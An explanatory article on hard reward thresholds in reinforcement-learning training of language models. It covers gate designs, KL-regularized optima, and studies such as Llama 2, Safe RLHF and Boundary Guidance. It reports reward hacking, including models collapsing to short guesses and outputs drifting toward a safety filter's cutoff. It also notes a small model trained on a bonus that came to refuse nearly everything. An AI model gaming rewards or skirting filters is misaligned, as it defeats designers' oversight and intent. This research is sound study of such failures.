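# How reinforcement-learning policies behave at hard reward thresholds

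## What is a reward gate?

A reward gate is a rule in reinforcement learning that uses one score to decide whether another counts. Designers use gates when they train a system on several rewards, such as helpfulness and safety, and do not want a high score on one to make up for a low score on the other. If the safety score passes a cutoff, the system earns its helpfulness score; otherwise it earns nothing, a penalty, or a different score. When the reward changes abruptly at the cutoff, two nearly identical outputs can earn very different rewards, and training acts on that difference.

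### Training against a reward

The policy is the rule for choosing actions that is being trained. For a language model, it assigns a probability π(y|x) to each possible output y, given a prompt x. A reward model is a second model, usually trained on human preferences between outputs, that assigns a number to a prompt and output. In the training loop Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the policy generates outputs for a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer uses the scores to update the policy by gradient steps. For mathematics and code, a program that checks the answer can replace the reward model. Lambert notes in his course slides that the algorithms stay the same.

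Policy-gradient training needs a direction in which to change the policy's weights, and it gets one from samples:

gradient = average of R(x, y) · ∇ log π(y|x)

The score-function gradient pushes up each sampled output's log-probability in proportion to its reward R. The algorithm usually subtracts a baseline from the reward first, so that below-average outputs become less likely. Computing this gradient doesn't require differentiating the reward, so a designer can choose a reward with a jump in it. GRPO, a common variant for language models, samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

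Most recipes also charge the policy for moving away from the model it started as, the reference policy π_ref. The full objective is then

average R(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of log(π/π_ref). It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy puts weight on outputs that the reference policy found unlikely. The KL weight β sets the price. The penalty is there partly because reward models make mistakes: a policy that drifts far enough tends to find outputs that score well without being good, which is what people mean by reward hacking.

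### Why gate, when adding is simpler?

The obvious way to combine two scores is a weighted sum. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI adds a helpfulness score to a weighted sum of features, such as a grader model's estimate of the probability that a reply contains judgmental language. In a sum, a large enough gain on one score can offset a loss on another. If the safety terms can subtract at most 1 point, an unsafe output that is 1.2 points more helpful still scores higher than a safe one. A sum can still work if the weights are fitted carefully to avoid this. Mu and colleagues fitted theirs to synthetic completions with a known ranking, and their model scored 97.1 on a combined measure of safety and usefulness, against 91.7 for a baseline trained on human feedback.

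Weighting the scores is more likely to fail when one is much easier to earn than the other. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to answer correctly and stay under 4,000 tokens. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often responses exceeded the limit. The policy clearly prioritized the length target less only when the weight was cut to 0.25.

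Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) report a harsher case in *Multi-Reward Hacking*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and another for a response under 200 tokens. When the two rewards were added with equal weight, the model ended up giving nine-token guesses. It solved 22% of held-out problems within four attempts, compared with 63% for the same model trained on correctness alone. Weighting correctness at 0.9 and length at 0.1 gave 21%. In another setting, where the second reward was given for any negative final answer, the 0.9/0.1 split protected Qwen3-4B, but every weighting they tried failed on the smaller Qwen3-1.7B.

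Part of the reason is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Suppose a model gives eight responses to a hard problem, none correct and only one short, and brevity earns a reward of w. The short response gets w and the other seven get 0. When GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, w cancels, so the short response gets an advantage of √7, about 2.65, whether w is 0.5 or 0.01. On prompts that the model cannot yet solve, a small weight on the easy reward therefore has the same effect as a large one.

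A reward gate removes credit entirely, rather than reducing it, when a response fails a condition. Li and colleagues gave 0 for any wrong answer, ½ for a correct long one and 1 for a correct short one. Trained this way, Qwen3-4B solved 58% of problems with responses 44% shorter than under correctness-only training. Liu and colleagues likewise gave the length reward only to correct responses. On the AIME competition problems, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3% under GRPO and from 53.1% to 57.7% under their own method, which normalizes each reward separately. But many more responses exceeded the length limit (29.2% instead of 2.1% under GRPO). In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of training runs on one or a few GPUs, Verma (2026) recommends adding a gate once a policy has started to game a multi-part reward.

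Li and colleagues also tested a gate that failed. It gave a reward of 1 when a response was both correct and short, and 0 otherwise, so a wrong answer earned nothing. Qwen3-4B still collapsed to nine-token guesses, exactly as it had under the sum. The version that worked differs only in that passing the gate earns some reward by itself. Li and colleagues used synthetic second rewards that they designed to be easy, so the experiments show that sums can fail badly, but not how often they do in ordinary training.

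### Four forms

The gate score, s, is the number that the rule compares with a cutoff τ. The policy earns the quality score, h, once the gate is open. Higher is better for both. The gating model is whatever produces s, such as a reward model, a classifier or a unit test.

A zero-out gate pays the quality score or nothing:

R = h if s ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise.

An override gate pays a different score below the cutoff, most simply the gate score itself:

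R = h if s ≥ τ, and s otherwise.

A fixed-penalty gate charges the same amount c for every failure:

R = h if s ≥ τ, and −c otherwise.

The product has no cutoff at all:

R = s · h.

The first three are hard gates, because the reward jumps at τ. The jump is h for the zero-out gate, h − τ for the override gate and h + c for the fixed penalty. The product falls smoothly to zero as s does. Strictly it is not a gate, but it does a gate's work at the bottom of the scale, and if the gating model only ever returns 0 or 1 it turns into a zero-out gate. Between the two lie soft gates, which replace the step with a sigmoid or some other gradual curve. For an output with h = 0.8, a cutoff of 0.15 and c = 0.5, the four rules pay:

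| Form | s = 0.05 | s = 0.14 | s = 0.15 | s = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-out gate | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Override gate | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Fixed penalty | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Product | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.48 |

Adding a constant c to every reward turns the fixed penalty into a zero-out gate with quality score h + c. This does not change which policy is best, and GRPO subtracts the group mean anyway. The penalty mainly changes the size of the jump at the threshold relative to the differences in quality above it.

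Passing a gate can also lower the reward. With a zero-out gate, this happens whenever h is negative, because an output that fails gets zero. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training safer agents against written rubrics, gives a reward of −0.5 to any run that hits the token limit before finishing. A finished run gets its rubric score, minus 0.6 if the final response has an empty reasoning trace, so a finished run with an empty trace and a rubric score under 0.1 would get less than one that never finished.

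The safety reward in the Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) avoids the problem by taking a minimum. If the guard model classifies the reasoning or the answer as unsafe, the reward is min(−10, h), where h is a helpfulness score from a separate reward model. The reward is min(−5, h) for a refusal and h for anything else. The penalty therefore never raises a failing output's reward, however low h is. The Qwen team penalizes refusals because a reward for safety alone can teach a model to refuse everything.

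### The Llama 2 rule

Meta used an override gate in 2023 to train Llama 2-Chat, an open-weight chat model. It had two reward models, one for safety and one for helpfulness, because a single model has trouble doing well at both. Each returned a score between 0 and 1. Meta also tagged the prompts that might draw unsafe responses. The combined score was

R = s if the prompt carries the tag or s < 0.15, and h otherwise.

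The cutoff of 0.15 had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55 for catching unsafe responses on Meta's own test set. After applying the cutoff, Meta took the logit of the scores, ln(R/(1 − R)), which undoes the squashing that had put them between 0 and 1. It then whitened the scores, which ordinarily means subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Meta did this for stability and to balance the scores against the KL penalty, whose weight β it set at 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones.

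If a response to an untagged prompt has a helpfulness score of 0.8 and a safety score just below the 0.15 cutoff, the rule uses the safety score, and the reward is about logit(0.15) = −1.73. At the cutoff, the rule switches to the helpfulness score, and the reward becomes logit(0.8) = 1.39. An arbitrarily small improvement in the safety score can therefore raise the reward by 3.12 points before whitening.

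The size of the jump depends on helpfulness, h. It is 1.73 at h = 0.5 and zero at h = 0.15. Below 0.15, passing the cutoff lowers the reward. A harmless but useless response with h = 0.05 earns −2.94 if it passes, 1.21 less than it would just short of the cutoff.

Whitening rescales the jump by an amount that depends on the batch. Suppose a batch held only the two values −1.73 and 1.39. If half the responses fell on each side of the cutoff, the whitened jump would be 2 standard deviations. If only 1% fell below it, the jump would be about 10, because whitening divides by the standard deviation, which is small when nearly all the rewards are identical. Real batches contain more varied rewards, so these numbers show only the direction of the effect, which is that the whitened jump grows as failures become rarer.

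Below the cutoff, the Llama 2 rule still gives safer responses a higher reward. Raising the safety score s from 0.05 to 0.14 leaves a response below the cutoff but raises its reward from −2.94 to −1.82, and because the rule uses a logit, the reward rises fastest at the lowest scores. A zero-out gate gives both responses 0, so when every sampled response fails, the rewards don't show which failures were less bad. Above the cutoff, the two rules are alike. On an untagged prompt, safety scores of 0.16 and 0.99 affect the reward equally, and only the helpfulness score and the KL penalty separate the two responses. On tagged prompts, the Llama 2 rule doesn't use the helpfulness score, so the reward doesn't jump at the cutoff.

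### Safe-completions and SafeCtrl-RL

OpenAI's more recent safety training multiplies a helpfulness score, h, by a safety score, s. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes this reward, r = h · s, which OpenAI used in training GPT-5. Both scores range from 0 to 1. A response with a severe or definite violation of the content policy gets s = 0, so its reward is zero however helpful it is. Full compliance gets s = 1, and borderline or minor violations fall in between. The helpfulness score also counts indirect help, such as a well-explained refusal that offers safe alternatives, so a refusal need not score near zero.

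Suppose a detailed answer to a question about explosives scores h = 0.9 and s = 0.3, and a general one scores h = 0.6 and s = 1. Their rewards under the product h × s are 0.27 and 0.60. If h stayed the same, any increase in the first answer's safety would raise its reward. But among outputs with s = 0, the reward is 0 whatever the value of h, just as it is below the threshold of a zero-out gate.

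Yuan and colleagues compared two otherwise matched models and found that the safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts, those with both legitimate and harmful applications, and about as safe on the rest. The models differed in the whole safety-training procedure, including its supervised stage, so the comparison does not separate the effect of multiplying the scores from the effect of grading outputs instead of refusals.

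*SafeCtrl-RL* (Orme, Yu and Tan, 2026) adds a hard cutoff to a multiplicative reward. The policy is a small agent, not a language model, that picks one of eleven strategies for rewriting a chatbot's system prompt while the chatbot's weights stay fixed. An evaluator scores each reply for quality q and safety s, and the agent's reward is q⁶ · s⁴. If any critical safety metric, such as toxicity or hate, falls below a cutoff (for example, 0.8), the reward is zero.

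The exponents reduce the reward considerably before the cutoff applies. With q = 0.9 and s = 0.8, the product is 0.22, so if the lowest critical metric were also 0.8, the reward would jump by 0.22 at the gate, compared with 0.9 for a plain zero-out gate on quality. Orme and colleagues report their results on the ungated product, which averaged 0.82 across four chatbots with the agent and 0.31 without it, so they don't measure the cutoff's own contribution.

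## Where does the best policy sit when reward jumps at a cutoff?

With a KL penalty, the best policy concentrates just past the cutoff only if going further lowers quality. A hard gate opens just as fully for an output that barely passes as for one that passes by a wide margin, so the gate itself doesn't reward a wider margin. If quality doesn't depend on the gate score, the gate causes no extra concentration near the cutoff. If quality rises with the gate score, the policy ends up well past the cutoff.

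### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, the policy that maximizes average reward minus β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy starts from the reference policy's probabilities and reweights each output by an exponential in its reward. If two outputs differ in reward by 0.1, then at β = 0.1 the better one's odds against the other rise by a factor of e, about 2.7. At β = 0.01, Meta's setting for the smaller Llama 2 models, they rise by a factor of about 22,000.

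The formula follows from a balancing argument, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out line by line. Adding a little probability to output y changes the objective at the rate

R(y) − β · (log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1)

At the optimum, this rate must be the same for every output. If it weren't, we could raise the objective by moving probability from an output with a low rate to one with a high rate. So log(π/π_ref) must equal R/β plus a constant, which is the formula above.

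Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gets the same result without calculus. Rearranged for this objective, his argument is that for any policy π

average R − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The last KL term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only optimum. Any other policy falls short of it by β times that policy's divergence from π*. The proof needs Z to be finite, which it is whenever the reward has an upper limit, and it covers continuous scores as well as lists of discrete outputs. Control theorists had versions of this result by 2007, and Dymetman writes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

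### Adding the gate

A zero-out gate pays failing outputs nothing, and since exp(0) = 1, they get no boost:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) / Z if s < τ, and π_ref(y) · exp(h/β) / Z if s ≥ τ

To get the distribution of gate scores, add up all the outputs that share a score. Let p_ref(s) be how often the reference policy produces gate score s, and let W(s) be the average of exp(h/β) over its outputs with that score. Then

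p*(s) = p_ref(s) / Z if s < τ, and p_ref(s) · W(s) / Z if s ≥ τ

Below the cutoff, the distribution shrinks but keeps its shape. Above it, only W can change the shape. An override gate that gives reward s below the cutoff would instead weight failing outputs by exp(s/β), so the remaining failures would shift towards the cutoff.

Suppose every passing output has the same quality H, so the reward depends only on whether an output passes. Then W is exp(H/β) at every passing score, and the part of the reference distribution above the cutoff is multiplied by a single constant. If one passing output was twice as likely as another before training, it still is afterwards. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, work through this case for a verifier that returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. As β goes to zero, the optimum approaches the reference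 policy with its wrong answers filtered out and the relative probabilities of its correct answers unchanged. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, showed that this filtered policy has the smallest KL divergence from the reference policy among all policies whose outputs always meet a given yes/no condition.

So a hard threshold alone gives the policy no reason to concentrate its outputs just above the cutoff. All passing outputs earn the same reward, whatever their margin, and the KL penalty discourages shifting probability among them.

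The best policy doesn't necessarily pass the gate, either. With H/β = 5, its odds of passing are e⁵, or about 148, times the reference policy's. If the reference policy passes 15.9% of the time, the best policy passes 96.6% of the time, but if the reference rate is 0.1%, the best policy's rate is only 12.9%. In the second case, always passing would incur a KL penalty of log(1,000) · β, or about 6.9β, for only 5β in reward.

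### Why hugging needs a conflict

Threshold hugging means that a policy's outputs cluster closer to the cutoff τ than the reference policy's passing outputs do. The best policy does this only if W(s) falls as the gate score s rises past τ. When the gate score determines quality, W falls exactly when quality does.

Under the Llama 2 rule, a policy gains nothing by staying near the cutoff when asked for a soup recipe, because a safer answer needn't be any less helpful. For a question about mixing household chemicals, the most helpful answer that passes may be one that only just passes. Each prompt has its own optimum, so the same rule can keep answers near the cutoff for the chemicals question but not for the recipe. Economists reason similarly about taxpayers who keep their income just below a level at which their tax bill jumps.

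Outputs with the same gate score usually differ in quality, and the best of them contribute most to W because it is an average of exponentials. Average quality can therefore rise with the gate score while W falls. Suppose β = 0.1. Just past the cutoff, one output in 100 has quality 1 and the rest have quality 0, while further out every output has quality 0.5. Average quality rises from 0.01 to 0.5 as the gate score goes up, but W falls from 221 to 148, so the best policy still favours the cutoff. A designer who plotted average helpfulness against safety would miss this conflict.

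Hugging the cutoff does no harm if a bare pass is all the designer wants, but it does if the designer also values a wider margin and the cutoff is a crude substitute for that smoother goal. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the return on one and lowers it on the other. In one of their examples, the true reward is a bell curve over positions and the proxy is a step function. An agent can either stay put or move, which takes it to one of two other positions with equal probability. Moving has the higher true reward but staying has the higher proxy reward, so the step function reverses the ranking of the two policies even though it looks like a harmless simplification of the curve.

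### A worked example

Suppose the reference policy's gate scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the cutoff is τ = 1. Above the cutoff, quality is

h = H − c · (s − τ)

H is the quality at the cutoff, and c is the quality lost for each unit of gate score beyond it. This example uses H/β = 5, which is an illustrative value, not a measured one.

Above the cutoff, the best policy's distribution is the normal curve multiplied by a falling exponential. Completing the square shows that the product is another normal curve of the same width, centred on −c/β. The passing outputs are the part of that curve beyond 1, and a larger c/β moves the centre further below the cutoff, so the tail beyond it drops faster. The mean distance past the cutoff is

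φ(a)/(1 − Φ(a)) − a, with a = τ + c/β

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is its cumulative probability.

| c/β | Mean distance past the cutoff | Share of passing outputs within 0.25 of the cutoff | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.288 | 8% | 99.3% |
| 0 | 0.525 | 33% | 96.6% |
| 2 | 0.283 | 57% | 92.9% |
| 4 | 0.187 | 73% | 89.2% |

At c/β = 0 there is no conflict, and the passing outputs have the same distribution as before training. A third of them lie within 0.25 of the cutoff, because the normal density is already falling there. A concentration of outputs near the cutoff is therefore not enough to show hugging, and the trained policy's passing outputs have to be compared with the reference policy's.

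With a conflict, the average distance falls by nearly half at c/β = 2 and by almost two thirds at c/β = 4. The pass rate also falls, because a typical pass earns less reward. At c/β = 4, an output with a gate score of 2.25 earns zero, the same as a failure, and outputs with higher gate scores earn even less.

At c/β = −2, quality rises with the gate score. Nearly every output passes, and the passing outputs average 1.288 past the cutoff, more than twice as far as with the gate alone.

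### What happens as β goes to zero

The table varies the conflict while holding H/β at 5, but lowering β raises both ratios. With H = 5 and c = 2, setting β = 1 gives a mean distance of 0.283 and a pass rate of 92.9%, as in the table. At β = 0.5, they are 0.187 and 99.9%. At β = 0.1, the mean distance is 0.047 and almost everything passes. For small β, the distance is roughly β/c, and as β approaches 0, the whole policy concentrates at the cutoff. A weaker KL penalty therefore moves the policy closer to the cutoff while reducing failures, so a rising pass rate is not evidence of a safe margin.

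*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general rule that, as β goes to zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-reward responses that the reference policy can produce. With a steady conflict, those are the responses with the lowest passing gate scores. If quality keeps rising past the cutoff before falling, they are the responses at the peak. If quality is constant, all passing responses tie for the highest reward, and the limiting policy keeps them in the same relative proportions as the reference policy. In the example, the mean distance then stays at 0.525 however small β gets.

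When β is exactly zero, however, all policies that produce only top-reward outputs are equally optimal. Some training recipes drop the KL term, and Kruszewski and colleagues point out that nothing then protects the diversity of the outputs. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) likewise warns that pure reward maximization can put all of a policy's probability on a single top-scoring response. If the gate is the whole reward, that response could be just past the cutoff or far beyond it, depending on the path training took.

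### A limit on each response, or on the average?

A gate applies to each response separately. A designer can instead limit an average over many responses, which leads to a different optimum. Khalifa and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a text generator. Requiring every text to be about sports constrains each output, while requiring half of the texts to mention a female character constrains the collection as a whole, so no single text can break that requirement.

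In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm as a cost. They first aimed to maximize helpfulness while keeping the cost of every response at or below zero. Because that is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, they limited the average cost instead. Their method subtracts λ times the cost from the helpfulness score. During training, λ rises when the average cost is over the limit and falls when it is under.

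*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) writes this problem with the KL penalty included. By the same argument as before, its optimum is proportional to

π_ref(y) · exp((h − λ · C)/β)

This formula has no jump. Lowering the cost by one unit earns the same credit whether the response is already very safe or dangerous. If the policy would exceed the limit when left alone, λ settles at the value that puts the average cost exactly on the limit. Otherwise, λ is zero and has no effect on the policy.

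In the normal example, let the cost be −s, let quality fall by c per unit of gate score over the whole range, and require an average gate score of at least 1. The optimum shifts the whole bell curve to a mean of 1, with a standard deviation of 1, so half of the responses fall below 1 and 16% fall below 0. Increasing c doesn't change this distribution, because λ rises to offset it (λ = c + β). With the gate and c/β = 2, only 7.1% of responses fall below 1. Requiring every response to pass would reduce that share to zero and leave the passing responses distributed as they are under the gate.

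Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call the problem "safety compensation". In their smallest example, a model answers two prompts, with safety costs of −10 and 5. The average cost is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though its second answer is unsafe. A gate prevents this because a very safe answer to one prompt can't offset an unsafe answer to another.

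They also started training from a model whose average cost was already under the limit even though nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training with a limit on average cost made it no safer. When they penalized only the positive part of each response's cost, so that safe responses couldn't offset unsafe ones, the number of unsafe responses fell.

Peng and colleagues chose that starting point to expose the problem, and a limit on the average doesn't always leave so many violations. Over three rounds of training with Dai and colleagues' method, the share of responses that human raters labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Their limit also included an adjustable margin, which can push the average further into the safe range. More recent methods don't rely on a plain average. HC-RLHF requires a high-confidence safety guarantee, and RAD constrains the distribution of costs.

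### What the derivation assumes

The formula for π* assumes a fixed gating model, but designers may retrain that model when they find failures. Dai and colleagues trained a new cost model for each of their three rounds, and from the second round on they added prompts that had drawn harmful answers. An output that barely passes the cutoff in one round could therefore fail in the next.

The exponential form also depends on the penalty being the reverse KL, which is an average over the trained policy's outputs. The forward KL instead averages log(π_ref/π) over the reference policy's outputs. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the choice between the two determines the family of distributions the optimum can belong to.

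A bigger assumption is that training reaches the optimum. Skalse and colleagues warn against relying on this, since reinforcement learning often settles on worse policies. Kruszewski and colleagues argue that ordinary training tends to concentrate on a small part of the ideal distribution, even when that distribution is diverse. They trained a model to match the filtered distribution more directly and tested it on theorems in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. With suitable settings, it had the best coverage of the methods they compared, proving the most theorems at least once in 256 attempts. GX-Chen and colleagues dispute part of the explanation, arguing that the common idea of reverse KL as inherently "mode seeking" doesn't necessarily carry over to this kind of training.

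More direct evidence that the formula leaves something out comes from training runs that periodically replace the reference policy with the current policy. According to the formula, k rounds of this lead to the same optimum as a single run with a KL weight of β/k. In the normal example, two rounds would raise c/β from 2 to 4 and H/β from 5 to 10, which brings the outputs closer to the cutoff. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested this equivalence and found that it held for the reward model's score, but that the true reward was significantly higher with the resets than with a lower β. The formula can therefore predict how well a policy will score without predicting which high-scoring outputs it will produce. For the same reason, the distances in the table locate the optimum, but a given trained model may be elsewhere.

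Finally, the formula assumes that training can find every output to which the reference policy gives any probability. Suppose the reference policy passes once in 1,000 attempts and H/β = 20. The best policy then fails only about twice in a million attempts. But if training samples eight responses per prompt, only 0.8% of the groups contain a pass at the start. Verma reports that gating on correctness worked in his runs because the answer score gave partial credit, which kept the gate open for a meaningful fraction of responses. For tasks where almost nothing passes, he recommends supervised training on examples first, partial credit, or starting with easier problems.

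## Do trained models settle just past the cutoff?

There appears to be no direct evidence that trained language models settle just past the cutoff. Researchers have argued that training against a filter pulls outputs to its edge, and several groups have published gate scores or costs from trained models. But a direct test would train a model against a hard gate and compare its passing outputs with those of the original model, and none of these experiments does that. The indirect evidence is mixed. In simulated control tasks, average costs settle close to their limits, but in language models they can end up well within them.

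### The claim about filters

Companies often deploy a chat model with a safety classifier, which reads each answer and replaces those it judges unsafe with a refusal. They can then train the model so that the classifier blocks it less often. In *Don't Walk the Line*, Ball and Haupt (2026) claim that this training often pushes answers towards the classifier's cutoff, where they look just safe enough to pass. Near the cutoff, small classifier errors block harmless answers and let harmful ones through.

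Ball and Haupt use the claim to motivate their method but don't test it. Whether it holds should depend on the reward. If training penalizes the classifier's unsafe score directly, lowering that score always increases the reward, so the model has no incentive to stop just past the cutoff. If training only rewards a pass, the best policy stays near the cutoff only when answers there are better in some other way, as derived in the previous section. That is plausible for jailbreaks (prompts written to trick a model into breaking its rules), because more detail can make an answer both more useful to the user and more likely to trigger the filter.

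### Why the edge is a bad place to be

Ball and Haupt also prove that outputs at the cutoff are worth the least to the whole system. Their score t runs opposite to the gate score s, so a higher t means a less safe output, and the filter blocks anything with t ≥ τ. Let U₀(t) be the average value of showing outputs with score t, and U₁(t) the average value of blocking them. The theorem assumes that U₀ never rises with t, U₁ never falls with t, and the designer chose the cutoff optimally, so that U₀(τ) = U₁(τ).

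The proof considers scores on each side of the cutoff τ. Below τ, the filter shows the output, and U₀(t) is at least U₀(τ) because U₀ never increases with t. Above τ, the filter blocks the output, and U₁(t) is at least U₁(τ) because U₁ never decreases with t. The two curves meet at τ, so no other score has a lower value than τ does.

The assumption about U₁ follows from three simpler ones. A higher score must mean a higher chance that the output is unsafe. Blocking an unsafe output must be at least as good as blocking a safe one. Within each of these two groups, the value of blocking must not fall as the score rises.

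Suppose t equals the probability that an output is unsafe. Showing a safe output is worth 1, and showing an unsafe one is worth −1. Blocking a safe output is worth −0.5, and blocking an unsafe one is worth 0. The expected value is then U₀ = 1 − 2t for showing the output and U₁ = −0.5 · (1 − t) for blocking it. The two are equal at t = 0.6, where the system's value is −0.2. The value rises to 1 for outputs that are certainly safe, but only to 0 for outputs that are certainly unsafe.

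The theorem doesn't really require an optimal cutoff. If the designer sets τ at 0.5 instead, the value is still lowest at the cutoff, but it now drops abruptly from 0 just below the cutoff to −0.25 at it, then climbs again. This helps justify Ball and Haupt's experiments, which used a cutoff of 0.5 without showing that it was optimal.

Ball and Haupt's next step is weaker. They treat the system's value as increasing with distance from the cutoff, |t − τ|, but the theorem only ranks outputs on the same side. In the example with τ = 0.6, an output at t = 0.4 is worth 0.2 and one at t = 1 is worth 0, although the second is twice as far from the cutoff. The theorem also assumes a fixed generator, but training changes which outputs receive a given score, so a score that was reliable before training may become less so. Ball and Haupt acknowledge that their method could increase the number of outputs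 that the classifier is confident but wrong about.

Nothing in the proof predicts where a trained model's outputs will go.

### Paying a model to keep away

The remedy, which Ball and Haupt call Boundary Guidance, adds a bonus for distance from the cutoff:

R = u + |t − 0.5|

Here u is a helpfulness score from a reward model, and t is the probability that Llama Guard 2, an open safety classifier with 8 billion parameters, assigns to "unsafe". Four instruction-tuned models were trained with GRPO: Qwen2.5 at 0.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and Gemma-2-9B. The 7,880 training prompts were 4,000 jailbreaks, 3,000 ordinary instructions and 880 harmful questions. Completions were limited to 96 tokens.

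The bonus moved the scores as intended. On jailbreak prompts, the share of outputs with t outside the range 0.1 to 0.9 rose from 80% to 97% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, from 87% to 97% for the 7B model, from 92% to 100% for the 14B model and from 93% to 97% for Gemma. On ordinary prompts, the share was already at least 99% before training.

These shares are weak evidence about whether models hug the cutoff. The range covers most of the scale, so an output inside it need not be near 0.5. The figures also combine clearly safe outputs with clearly unsafe ones. And a model could drift towards the cutoff without entering the range. If its passing outputs moved from t = 0.001 to t = 0.05, they would still count as far away. At least 80% of the original models' outputs on jailbreaks were already outside the range, but those models had not trained against this filter, so they can't show what such training does.

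To measure safety, Ball and Haupt ran each model with the filter and had GPT-4.1 rate harmfulness from 0 to 3 and helpfulness from 1 to 4. Harmfulness fell in all four models, for example from 0.19 to 0.04 for Qwen2.5-7B. Helpfulness rose significantly in two models and didn't change significantly in the other two. On harmful prompts, though, the three larger models became less helpful.

### Does any comparison isolate hugging?

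The main comparison is with the original models. To test the claim about filters, Ball and Haupt would also have needed a model trained to avoid the filter, and they didn't train one. They did train models on the reward model alone (u) and on the bonus alone (|t − 0.5|). Average harmfulness was:

| Model | Original | Reward model alone | Both | Bonus alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
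| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

Training on the reward model alone achieved most or all of the reduction in harmfulness for the three Qwen models. Adding the bonus clearly lowered harmfulness only for Gemma. So the drop from 0.19 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5-7B isn't evidence that its outputs had been too close to the cutoff, because training that ignored the filter reduced harmfulness just as much.

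The bonus alone also reduced harmfulness, but the smallest model's helpfulness fell from 2.13 to 1.40 because it refused nearly everything. Ball and Haupt attribute this to the model's limited capacity. A simpler explanation is that a refusal is clearly safe and earns almost the whole bonus, and the bonus does not reward usefulness.

Another version of the reward comes closer to rewarding filter avoidance. A second classifier labeled each prompt as safe or unsafe, and the reward was 0.5 − t on safe prompts and t − 0.5 on unsafe ones, where t is the filter's score for the response. On safe prompts, the model therefore got more reward for responses with lower filter scores. But this reward keeps increasing past the cutoff, so we wouldn't expect it to make scores cluster just past that point. Ball and Haupt report its effect on helpfulness, harmfulness and the number of blocked responses, but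 not on the distribution of scores.

The results for the bonus also depend on the setup. When Ball and Haupt replaced GRPO with PPO, an older policy-gradient method, the bonus alone made no significant difference to Qwen2.5-7B. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge instead of GPT-4.1, the bonus alone still reduced harmfulness in all four models, but it raised helpfulness only for the 14B model and lowered it for the other three. Ball and Haupt ran each configuration once.

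### The bonus also pays for clearly unsafe text

An output with t = 1 earns the same bonus as one with t = 0. This makes sense only if a filter will block the t = 1 output, and the evaluation builds in that assumption by giving every blocked output the best possible harmlessness score. A model could therefore write more dangerous text and still look safer, as long as the filter caught it. The published averages don't show how often this happened under the main reward.

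On unsafe prompts, the version with labelled prompts rewarded only unsafe text. The number of responses the filter blocked rose from 33 to 305 for Qwen2.5-14B and from 88 to 360 for the 7B model. The filter missed some unsafe responses, and the 14B model's harmfulness roughly doubled, from 0.14 to 0.27. One answer that got through gave tips for cheating on a mathematics exam. Rewarding text that should be easy to block can therefore make the whole system more harmful, even with a filter in place. Removing the filter, or replacing it with one that misses different text, would remove the reason for rewarding such text.

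### Where average costs settle

Older evidence comes from Safe RLHF, which limits the average cost of a model's responses. If the limit constrains the model, the average should end up exactly on it. That can happen without any individual response being near the limit, so this doesn't test whether responses settle just past a cutoff, but it does test whether training stops where the theory predicts.

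Dai and colleagues updated the multiplier λ, the weight on cost, using a moving average of the costs:

ln λ_new = ln λ_old + α · λ_old · (average cost − limit)

The limit was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. The paper tracks λ and the average cost through the first round and reports that λ shrank once the model met the limit. It credits this with preventing an excessive focus on safety. In the third round, the responses mostly became more helpful while staying harmless.

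In later measurements, the average cost was well below the limit. Peng and colleagues used Safe RLHF to train Llama 3.2-3B, a small open model, with a cost limit of 0. The model's average cost on test prompts fell from 7.51 to −6.92, although 23% of its responses still had costs above 0. A public Safe RLHF model based on Alpaca-7B averaged −12.50.

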